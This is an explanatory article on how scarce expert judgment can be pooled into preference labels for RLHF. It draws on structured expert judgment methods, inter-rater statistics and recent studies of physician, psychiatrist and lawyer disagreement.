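# Pooling scarce expert judgment into preference labels for AI training

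## Preference labels and the shortage of people who can give them

A preference label is a recorded judgment of which of two outputs from an AI model is better. Developers of large language models collect these labels in bulk and train their models to produce more of what people chose. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks where an ordinary adult can tell a good answer from a bad one. In medicine, law, research mathematics and similar fields, few people can do this, and they often disagree. Risk analysts faced a similar shortage decades before language models existed. They learned to score experts on questions with known answers, weight their judgments by their scores, and have them revise those judgments in structured rounds. Hardly anyone has tried these methods directly on preference labels, so it is still unclear whether they would help.

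### From a choice to a training signal

Developers use preference labels late in a model's training, after they have trained it to predict the next word across a huge body of text and fine-tuned it on example answers that people wrote. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or caution there may be no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is the label, stored with the question and both answers.

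The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a 73% chance that A wins. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made, taken together, as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, the adjustment widens the gap a little, but if the rater chose B, which had only a 27% chance, the adjustment narrows the gap and is about 2.7 times as strong. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one does, whether it reflects the rater's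 insight or a mistake.

Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Pairwise choices therefore cannot determine the scores themselves, as Liu and colleagues note. This matters in specialised fields, where a rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous treatment plans produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two excellent plans.

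The developer uses the reward model to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to produce answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but an answer's score is the scaled logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to produce it than the starting model was. In both methods, the labels are the only source of information about what people want, and errors in them pass into the model.

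The harm done by labeling errors depends on whether they are random or shared among raters. Suppose well-informed people would choose A over B nine times in ten, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If raters mislabel one comparison in five at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.0. A still ranks above B, and more labels will make the estimate of that order more precise. Now suppose instead that the raters share a mistaken reason for liking B, and B wins 60% of the time. The fitted gap is −0.4, which wrongly ranks B above A, and more labels from similar raters only make that wrong estimate more precise.

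### Who can judge a specialised answer

Ordinary raters are likely to share the same errors when they compare specialised answers. A person without medical training who compares two treatment plans for a rare autoimmune disease can see which is longer, clearer and more confidently written, but not that one of them gets a dose wrong. Other untrained raters have only the same cues and will tend to make the same mistake, so hiring a thousand of them does little to correct it.

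Hiring doctors is the obvious remedy, and a large comparison from October 2026 gives some idea of how well it would work. Microsoft AI announced the comparison in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinicians. The system and physicians both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking about the patient's history, ordering tests, and deciding when to commit to a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system reached it in 80% and physicians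 in 47%.

The physicians worked alone, and The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them as general physicians. The technology site TechCrunch objected that in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would take on cases this difficult, as 박 (2026) relays in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. This is a fair objection to any claim that the system beats medicine at its best, and for someone recruiting raters it is almost the main finding. A medical licence and reference books did not qualify a person to solve these cases, so a recruiter who asks only for "a physician" may get someone who is wrong more often than right.

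The physicians were also producing diagnoses, which is a different task from comparing two that a model has produced. The study is therefore evidence about expertise and only indirectly about preference labels. As a rough estimate, if physicians chose between a right and a wrong diagnosis, recognising the right one in the 36% of cases they could have solved alone and guessing at random in the rest, 68% of their labels would be correct. The real figure could be higher, since seeing the right diagnosis may help a physician remember it, or lower, if the wrong answer is persuasive.

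Specialists should do better, but this needs to be checked. It is often unclear which specialty a difficult case belongs to. Whether to ask a rheumatologist or an infectious disease physician may depend on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. The models are also improving, so a rater may now be comparing two answers that are both better than the one he or she would have written. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports on an emergency room comparison by a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. Specialists may also know a subject well without knowing how far to trust their own judgment in it. Risk analysts have the best data on this. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 320 experts gave probabilities for quantities in their own fields, and a conventional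 statistical test would reject the stated probabilities of 227 of them as inaccurate.

### How risk analysts came to pool experts

Those studies belong to a tradition now called structured expert judgment, which grew out of problems that lacked data. For example, too few reactor cores have melted for an engineer to estimate the rate of meltdowns by counting past ones. Only a few people understand the equipment well enough to estimate the rate, and their estimates differ.

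In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the first well-known procedure for pooling expert judgment. In their Delphi method, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The anonymity was meant to keep a senior or talkative member from dominating the group.

The field of nuclear safety introduced written records of how expert judgment was gathered. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, documented each step its analysts took to obtain and use expert opinion, so that outside scientists could review the process. The record showed that the experts' assessments varied widely, which raised the questions of which experts to believe and how to combine many answers into one.

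Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed to settle both by testing the experts. He described the method, called the classical model, with two colleagues in 1988 and at book length in 1991. Experts answer two kinds of question without sharing their answers. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the organiser knows the answers or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not know them. Target questions are the ones the organiser wants answered. The experts' results on the seed questions determine how much weight each expert gets in the panel's answers to the target questions. Analysts have since used the method on the volcano at Montserrat, on investment banking, and on the World Health Organization's estimates of how much disease comes from contaminated food.

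Seed questions have to come from the field itself to tell experienced experts from inexperienced ones. In the 1988 work, the two groups did about equally well on general-knowledge questions, but the experienced experts did much better on questions from their own subject. The journal cases in Microsoft's study resemble seed questions in that they are real problems from the field, and each came with a diagnosis against which to mark the physicians.

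### Agreement and calibration

An organiser with a new expert panel and no seed questions can still measure one thing, which is how far the experts agree. The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Suppose two physicians each compare 100 pairs of answers, one from a new model and one from an old model, with these results:

| | Second physician chose new | Second physician chose old |
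|---|---|---|
| First physician chose new | 70 | 10 |
| First physician chose old | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. But each of them chose the new model 80 times, and two people who picked the new model at that rate without reading anything would agree on about 68 pairs (64 where both pick the new model and 4 where both pick the old). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

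kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each physician had chosen the new model only half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.6. Raw agreement of 80% can therefore reflect quite different levels of agreement beyond chance, depending on how lopsided the choices are.

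When raters give scores instead of choices, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from noise. Suppose one physician scores three answers 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and another scores them 6, 8 and 10. One version of the statistic counts the constant two-point difference as disagreement and gives 0.67. Another version ignores it and gives 1. The second version is more relevant to preference labels, because both physicians would pick the same winner from any two of these answers.

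None of these numbers measures whether anyone is right. Two physicians who trained under the same mistaken teacher may have a kappa of 1. Calibration, by contrast, measures how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events occur. If a physician is 70% sure on each of fifty comparisons and gets 35 right, the stated probabilities are well calibrated. A physician who states the same probabilities but gets only 25 right is overconfident and did no better than chance. A physician who answers "50%" to every comparison can be well calibrated while contributing nothing, so the classical model also scores how concentrated an expert's probabilities are. The model uses both scores to weight experts, but only calibration requires the true answers, which is why seed questions are needed.

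Which of two answers is better may have no true value, unlike the quantities that risk analysts ask about, such as how often a valve fails or how many people fall ill from contaminated food. Those quantities have true values even when nobody will observe them for years. In a medical case, the right diagnosis can separate two answers only when exactly one of them contains it. Suppose a system as accurate as Microsoft's answers the same hard case twice. If the two attempts were independent, both would contain the right diagnosis 69% of the time, and exactly one would contain it only 28% of the time. In practice, two attempts at the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the diagnosis will separate even fewer pairs.

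In the remaining pairs, the physician must choose on other grounds. For example, one answer may recommend an immediate biopsy and the other waiting two weeks. Part of that choice is factual, and a trial could in principle show which option leaves more patients alive. The choice also depends on how much weight to give a needless operation, the cost, or the patient's fears. Two excellent physicians may never agree on those weights, and no later observation will show that one of them was wrong. A seed question can establish which of them knows more medicine, but it is uncertain how much that should count when they disagree about what makes an answer good.

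## Finding out why the experts disagree

Two physicians comparing the two answers to the patient, one recommending an immediate biopsy and the other waiting two weeks, may choose differently for several reasons. One may be wrong about how often such a lump turns out to be cancer. The patient may have left out her age, so each physician pictured a different person. Or both may know the same facts and picture the same person, but one minds a needless operation more than the other does. If they had scored each answer separately instead of choosing between them, they could also have differed because one scores more harshly.

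Each explanation calls for its own remedy:

| Source of disagreement | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater misses seed questions, or reverses an earlier choice on the same pair | Give accurate raters more weight, or pool more raters |
| Missing information | Raters report different assumptions about the case | Describe the case better, or tell raters what to assume |
| Strictness | One rater's scores are lower throughout, but in much the same order | Rescale each rater's scores |
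| Values or professional approach | Each rater follows a consistent rule, and the split survives shared facts | Keep the views apart |

An organiser who mistakes a difference in values for error will give a competent physician less weight for holding a minority view, while the opposite mistake preserves an error as a legitimate view. A disagreement can also have more than one of these sources. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of rater disagreement, gives the example of ambiguous wording that different groups read in consistently different ways. Better wording would help there, even though the split looks like a difference between the raters.

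The direct evidence from preference labels concerns ordinary raters. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers, raters disagreed about the winner in about 39% of pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer, the figure was 24%. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Raters wanted different amounts of detail in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The request could be read in two ways in 20% and 22%, respectively. Errors in the answers, which some raters missed or minded less than others, contributed to disagreement in 14% and 24%.

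Error caused a minority of the disagreements, but sorting them by cause required judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. The proportions may also differ in specialised work, because a wrong dose is harder to spot than a long-winded answer.

### What the HealthBench judgments show

The largest analysis of expert disagreement is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models. The paper analyses rubric judgments, not preference labels. For each judgment, a physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, such as whether the response sends the user to emergency care when it should, and records whether the response meets the criterion. The paper covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511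 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that adds up four parts:

judgment = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Each judgment is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in these labels and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the particular case. The physician's specialty, the theme of the conversation and the wording of the criterion explained hardly any of it.

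Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these numbers with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between raters' average scores, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a rater's own reaction to particular cases, as when a physician is lenient in general but severe about antibiotics. Occasion noise is the difference between one rater's judgments of the same case at different times. The 2.4% corresponds to level noise, and Borgohain and Mariathas assign all the rest to pattern and occasion noise.

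The 81.8% figure from that last step overstates the noise. The model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences that both physicians see, such as one response meeting a criterion that another fails. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two physicians who judge the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no judgments the variance between raters within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation in labels. Differences in leniency, with a variance of 0.0043, make up about 4% of the disagreement, so the conclusion that leniency matters little still holds.

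The 2.4% measures differences in leniency, not skill, so it does not show that physicians are nearly interchangeable or that weighting them is pointless. Suppose 77% of responses meet their criteria. One physician identifies exactly those responses, while another passes 77% of responses at random. Their pass rates are identical, so the physician's identity explains none of the variance. Yet they agree on only 65% of cases, and an organiser who used only the first physician's labels would remove every error. It is unknown whether HealthBench's physicians differ in this way, because the data include no independently established right answers to score them against.

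Two further results have the same limitation. Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians who were statistical outliers, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But they identified the outliers by their grading patterns rather than their accuracy. They also found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had received, and they describe the test as too weak to rule out an effect.

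Missing information left a clearer trace. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted the conversations behind 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |

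The odds of experts splitting were 0.39 (0.28 / 0.72) when context was missing and 0.15 when nothing was uncertain, a ratio of 2.55. When only the medicine was uncertain, the ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

Borgohain and Mariathas caution that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. Most cases with missing context produced no dispute, and many complete ones did. Still, if better descriptions brought the dispute rate for incomplete cases down to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disputes in this subset, nearly a third, would disappear. This assumes that the missing context caused the extra disputes, but nobody added or removed context at random, and incomplete conversations may also have been graded on criteria that are harder to judge.

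The finding that medical uncertainty had no effect may not apply to preference labels. Physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a response acknowledges the uncertainty, which may be all a criterion requires. But when two answers recommend different treatments, a physician who must choose the better answer has to favor one treatment.

Better descriptions also have a drawback. Real patients leave things out, and a model should learn to handle that. If the organiser adds the patient's age to every question, the model gets no practice in asking for it. When a question should stay incomplete, the organiser can instead tell the raters how a good response should deal with the gap, for example by asking for the age before recommending surgery.

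No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so its data can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Collecting more judgments averages out occasion noise, which is random, but a consistent pattern may reflect knowledge or values that an organiser would want to keep. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, only 53% of the time. An organiser can check for occasion noise with little extra work by repeating some pairs unannounced in a later session, with the two answers in the opposite order.

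### Strict and lenient raters

Averages over 186 physicians can hide large differences in strictness on a single question. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations and had four models respond. For 50 of the responses, two clinicians judged whether the model dealt properly with the missing information or answered as confidently as if nothing were missing. One clinician passed 52% of the responses and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74%.

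These percentages imply that the clinicians passed 26 and 35 responses and differed on 13. The lenient clinician alone passed 11, and the strict clinician alone passed 2. Even if they had ranked the responses identically, they would have disagreed on 9 because of their different pass counts. Strictness could therefore account for most of the disagreement here, compared with about 4% across HealthBench. The task probably explains part of the contrast, because the clinicians had to decide how much caution is enough, and people can set that threshold almost anywhere. With only two clinicians, chance may explain some of it too.

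Rescaling corrects for differences in how strictly raters score. The usual method subtracts a rater's average score from each of that rater's scores, then divides the result by the spread of those scores. Strictness is a bigger problem for rubric scoring than for preference labels, because a rater who scores every answer lower by the same amount still prefers the same answer. It can still affect preference labels when raters may declare a tie, because a demanding rater may find two answers equally unacceptable when a lenient rater prefers one.

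Rescaling can also remove real differences if raters have scored different material. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), experts recorded far more errors in models' answers for Iraqi Arabic than for Egyptian Arabic. The Iraqi rate was 1.7 times the Egyptian one for invented facts, the most objective type of error, but more than 100 times as high for two types that depended on the grader's judgment. This suggests that the Iraqi graders were stricter, but the models may also have been worse at Iraqi Arabic. Adjusting both groups' scores to the same average would remove any real difference in the models' performance along with the difference in strictness. To separate the two, an organiser needs some answers that both groups have graded.

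Strictness can also reflect an expert's values. A clinician who fails more responses for overconfidence may have seen more patients come to harm from confident advice. Rescaling loses little if the organiser only wants to know which of two answers is better. But if the organiser wants to know whether an answer is safe enough to show to patients, rescaling removes the expert's threshold, which is part of their judgment.

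### Three psychiatrists, three approaches

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) investigates why specialists with similar training disagree. Three psychiatrists scored 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health problems. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, rather than choosing between responses. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

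Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for whether a response made the limits of an AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' scores differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where they deviated from their shared average by about 0.60 points. Self-harm was next at 0.57, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was lowest at 0.46. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically detectable but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

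The three psychiatrists' scores differed systematically, averaging 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. On most qualities the gap between the highest and lowest average was well under a point, but on the limits of an AI it was 1.69 points, with averages of 3.82 and 2.13. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 on this quality.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a distinct approach. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was content with most that could not. Expert B wanted responses that would lead a person to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure because the person might close the chat and not return. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for limits only when the response said explicitly that it came from an AI, not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that a response did not pose as therapy and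 suggested professional help. No fact about psychiatry settles whether A or C is right about limits, and an average of their scores represents neither standard.

For preference labels, though, the correlations exaggerate the problem, because Jafari and colleagues used the version that counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. Expert C's rule about disclosure would decide a comparison only when just one of the two answers contained the disclosure. Some of the difference would remain even after subtracting a constant from either expert's scores, because expert B's scores for empathy and for clear limits had a correlation of 0.90, while expert A's had a correlation of 0.40.

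Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing information. In the interviews, Expert B said that a rater has to imagine who will receive the response, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do." A line about the user's age, history and support at home might have removed some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to differences in approach. They argue that further discussion could not have resolved the rest without making someone give up a clinical philosophy, but they did not try it.

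With only three raters, nobody can tell whether an approach is common among experts or particular to one person. Expert C may represent a large group of culturally minded psychiatrists or just be one person with a firm view about disclaimers. All three raters trained in the United States. None scored a response twice, so part of the disagreement may be occasion noise, the variation in one person's scores from one time to the next. One argument for the consistency of expert C's approach is also shaky. Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every quality, but then interpret C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger, when by that definition they would mean C saw less. The researchers describe the study as proof that such disagreement can exist, and consider it essential to repeat the work with other panels before drawing broader conclusions.

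People's accounts of their own standards are an uncertain guide to how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts had given to AI-generated business proposals. They first gave the model only the expert's background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the match worse for seven experts and better for one. The small model may have used the criteria badly. Lin and colleagues also suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that criteria written down after the scoring are partly rationalisation. The psychiatrists, too, gave their explanations after they had finished. A better test would have experts state their approach beforehand and then check whether it predicts their choices on new pairs.

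Jafari and colleagues recommend something close to this. Experts would declare their approach before they start, and the organiser would store it with each judgment. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026), which concerns literary scholars who assess interpretations by language models, adds that the record should separate an expert's own doubt from disagreement between experts. If two experts each give answer A a 50% chance of being better, their average is 50%. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, although neither has much doubt. More evidence might help the undecided pair, but the confident pair's disagreement may require a decision about whose priorities the model should follow. Some training methods can use such unresolved disagreement, but they need the separate judgments as input.

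Merging experts' views without reconciling them can produce instructions that none of the experts would endorse. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from adapting HealthBench for Japan. Several physicians had contributed criteria to the same case, and under one of the resulting lists, a response would gain 7 points for advising the patient to stop a medication and lose 10 points for the same advice.

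### When a question has one right answer

Values should matter least in exam questions that have a single answer experts can check. Every question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing language models, is supposed to have such an answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them academics, wrote the questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had expert reviewers audit a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused trouble, and audited another 200. From this, they estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set.

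The disagreement rate depends on how many reviewers the organiser asks and what counts as a dispute. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues found a rate of about 18% when several reviewers examined a question and its author could reply. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented, so more than a quarter of the single objections were not upheld. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a paper several decades old. The rejected objections were errors by qualified people that a second qualified person could correct.

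Counting every objection also makes larger panels look more divided. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound questions, independently of the others, a panel of three will dispute 27% of them. HealthBench's 22.5% comes mostly from pairs of physicians, so it is not comparable with a rate from a panel of five.

A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found many more problems. The team, at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by language models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question and its answer were valid. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions were flawed.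 Scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions with a corrected problem or answer, and by 8 to 12 on the whole set. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the questions had a flawed problem or answer.

That is well above 15.4%, although the comparison is not quite fair. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one source of evidence, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards mistakes that models share, which would also raise the models' scores. But the original review was clearly weak, because Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Even a reviewer with a doctorate in the right subject can do little in that time to check a problem that takes an afternoon to work through.

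The kind of problem also differed by field. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at once, 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong and most of the rest were right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not determine the right answer to between two-thirds and three-quarters of these questions. Mathematicians can usually find out who made the mistake, but in other fields an organiser may have to leave a dispute unresolved even when everyone agrees that there is only one right answer.

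### From agreement to accuracy

An organiser who knows only how often two experts agree can estimate how often they are right, at the price of some strong assumptions. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, that each expert picks it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². Two wrong experts always agree, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. So

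agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and, if the experts do better than chance,

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Human graders in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and the graders are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Two graders with accuracy p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. Under these assumptions, each grader is wrong on fewer than one pair in five.

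The two experts might not be equally good. If one is right 95% of the time, the same 71% agreement implies that the other is right only 73% of the time. The organiser would then do much better to follow the stronger expert, whereas weighting would not help if the two were equal. Agreement between two people cannot show whether they are equally good.

Shared errors do more damage. Suppose that some pairs contain a trap, such as a confident citation of a guideline that has since changed, and that both experts always fall for it. On the remaining pairs their errors are independent. Agreement of 71% then fits very different levels of accuracy:

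| Share of pairs with a trap | Accuracy that fits 71% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 30% | 49% |

Unless we assume that the two experts' errors are independent, their 71% agreement rate shows only that their average accuracy is between 14.5% and 85.5%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the 29% of pairs on which they differ add 14.5 points to their average accuracy. On the other 71%, they may both be right or both be wrong. The estimate of 82% is close to the top of the range, so an organiser should treat it as a favourable case.

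Afrasyab's data show that unanimous agreement can be weak evidence when raters share a bias. Four language models from different companies graded the same 50 responses as the clinicians, and all four approved 31 of them. If each model had been right 82% of the time with independent errors, and half of the responses had been acceptable, unanimous approval would have been correct more than 99% of the time. The stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those 31 responses, and the more lenient one accepted 84%. The clinicians can also be wrong, and 31 responses is a small sample, but the most likely explanation is that all four models were too lenient in the same way.

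If the experts differ in values, there is no single right answer, so no figure for q is correct. Two psychiatrists who apply their own approaches without error will agree on 71% of pairs if their approaches conflict on the other 29%. They would both score 100% on seed questions about medical facts. Two experts with the same 71% agreement but independent errors would average 82% on seed questions that resemble the target questions, and two who are misled in the same way in a fifth of cases would average 61%.

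## Choosing what to ask the experts

A physician who is almost certain that answer A is better and one who would as soon toss a coin give the same label if both must simply name a winner. Nobody can recover the difference afterwards, so the form of the question limits what an organiser can learn about the experts. There are four main forms:

| Form of judgment | Work for the expert | What the organiser can score later | Missing from the record |
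|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Read both and name a winner | Accuracy, if one answer is known to be better | Certainty, size of the difference, reasons |
| Rubric score | Check one answer against every criterion, once someone has written the criteria | Accuracy on each criterion | Qualities that no criterion mentions |
| Probability that one answer is better | Read both and give a number | Accuracy and calibration | Size of the difference, reasons |
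| Estimate with an interval | Give several numbers for each quantity | Error of the best guess, and how often the intervals contain the truth | Anything that is not a quantity |

### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

The best evidence on comparisons and rubric scores comes from a study of lawyers. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The tasks came from a private collection built by Harvey, a legal AI company, to resemble work at large law firms. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three quality levels. Each prompt asked for the same level (excellent, good or intermediate) on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. This gave the answers an intended order that didn't depend on comparisons or rubrics.

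The lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, alternated between two methods. On one task, they compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. On the next, they scored three answers against a rubric that gave points for required content and deducted them for faults such as invented material. In all, the lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
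|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation of the pooled order with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgments reproduced the intended order exactly, and −1 means that they reversed it.

The time that comparisons save depends on how many answers the organiser wants to rank. Ranking three answers takes three comparisons or three rubric scores, and the comparisons take less than half as long. Six answers make 15 pairs, and comparing every pair takes 29 minutes at these speeds, about as long as six rubric scores.

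The lawyers spent 242 hours in total. Yang and colleagues valued this time at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the rest, although the firms donated their lawyers' time. At $125 an hour, a comparison that takes the median time costs $4 and a rubric score about $10. At $1,000 an hour, they cost $32 and $79. The choice of lawyer therefore affects the price more than the choice of method. *LexRubric* (2026) reports paying each legal expert only about $1.50 per item for rubric scoring.

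### Why pooling widened the gap

Single comparisons were only moderately more accurate than single rubric judgments, but pooling made the gap much larger. Each pair of quality levels within a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently favours the higher level with probability 0.669, the rate for comparisons, a majority of 17 will favour it 93% of the time. At 0.542, the rate for rubrics, the majority will favour it only 64% of the time. The actual results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order and pooled rubric scores 57%. Rank correlation exaggerates this difference, because with only three levels, a single swap of neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

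Averaging also makes essay grades more reliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. But averaging would not remove a bias that all 17 shared, such as a preference for long essays.

Pooling rubric scores also can't correct a rubric that misses the differences between answers. Adding lawyers makes the average score more stable, but it doesn't make the criteria more sensitive. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality levels on single criteria, the two answers tied about three-quarters of the time. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of the comparisons between them and lower in 10.5%.

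For preference labels, 66.9% is a better guide than 0.908. Claude wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level, so two lawyers almost never compared the same two texts. The pooled order therefore ranks the three prompts rather than individual answers. But a preference label concerns one particular pair of answers, and a developer may collect only one or two judgments on that pair. A reward model pools labels across similar pairs, so training might recover some of the benefit of pooling, but Yang and colleagues did not train one.

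### Length, prompts and untested rubrics

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers clearly did not follow that rule, but length did influence them. Twelve of them returned to judge 300 pairs again. In each pair, the excellent answer was unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

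Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model, in which L is the advantage from length and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the answers were equally long, the excellent one would win 57% of the time, and a majority of 17 lawyers would choose it 72% of the time instead of 93%. The estimate is imprecise, since other qualities could account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage. Some of L may not be bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to reach a word count may change more than its length.

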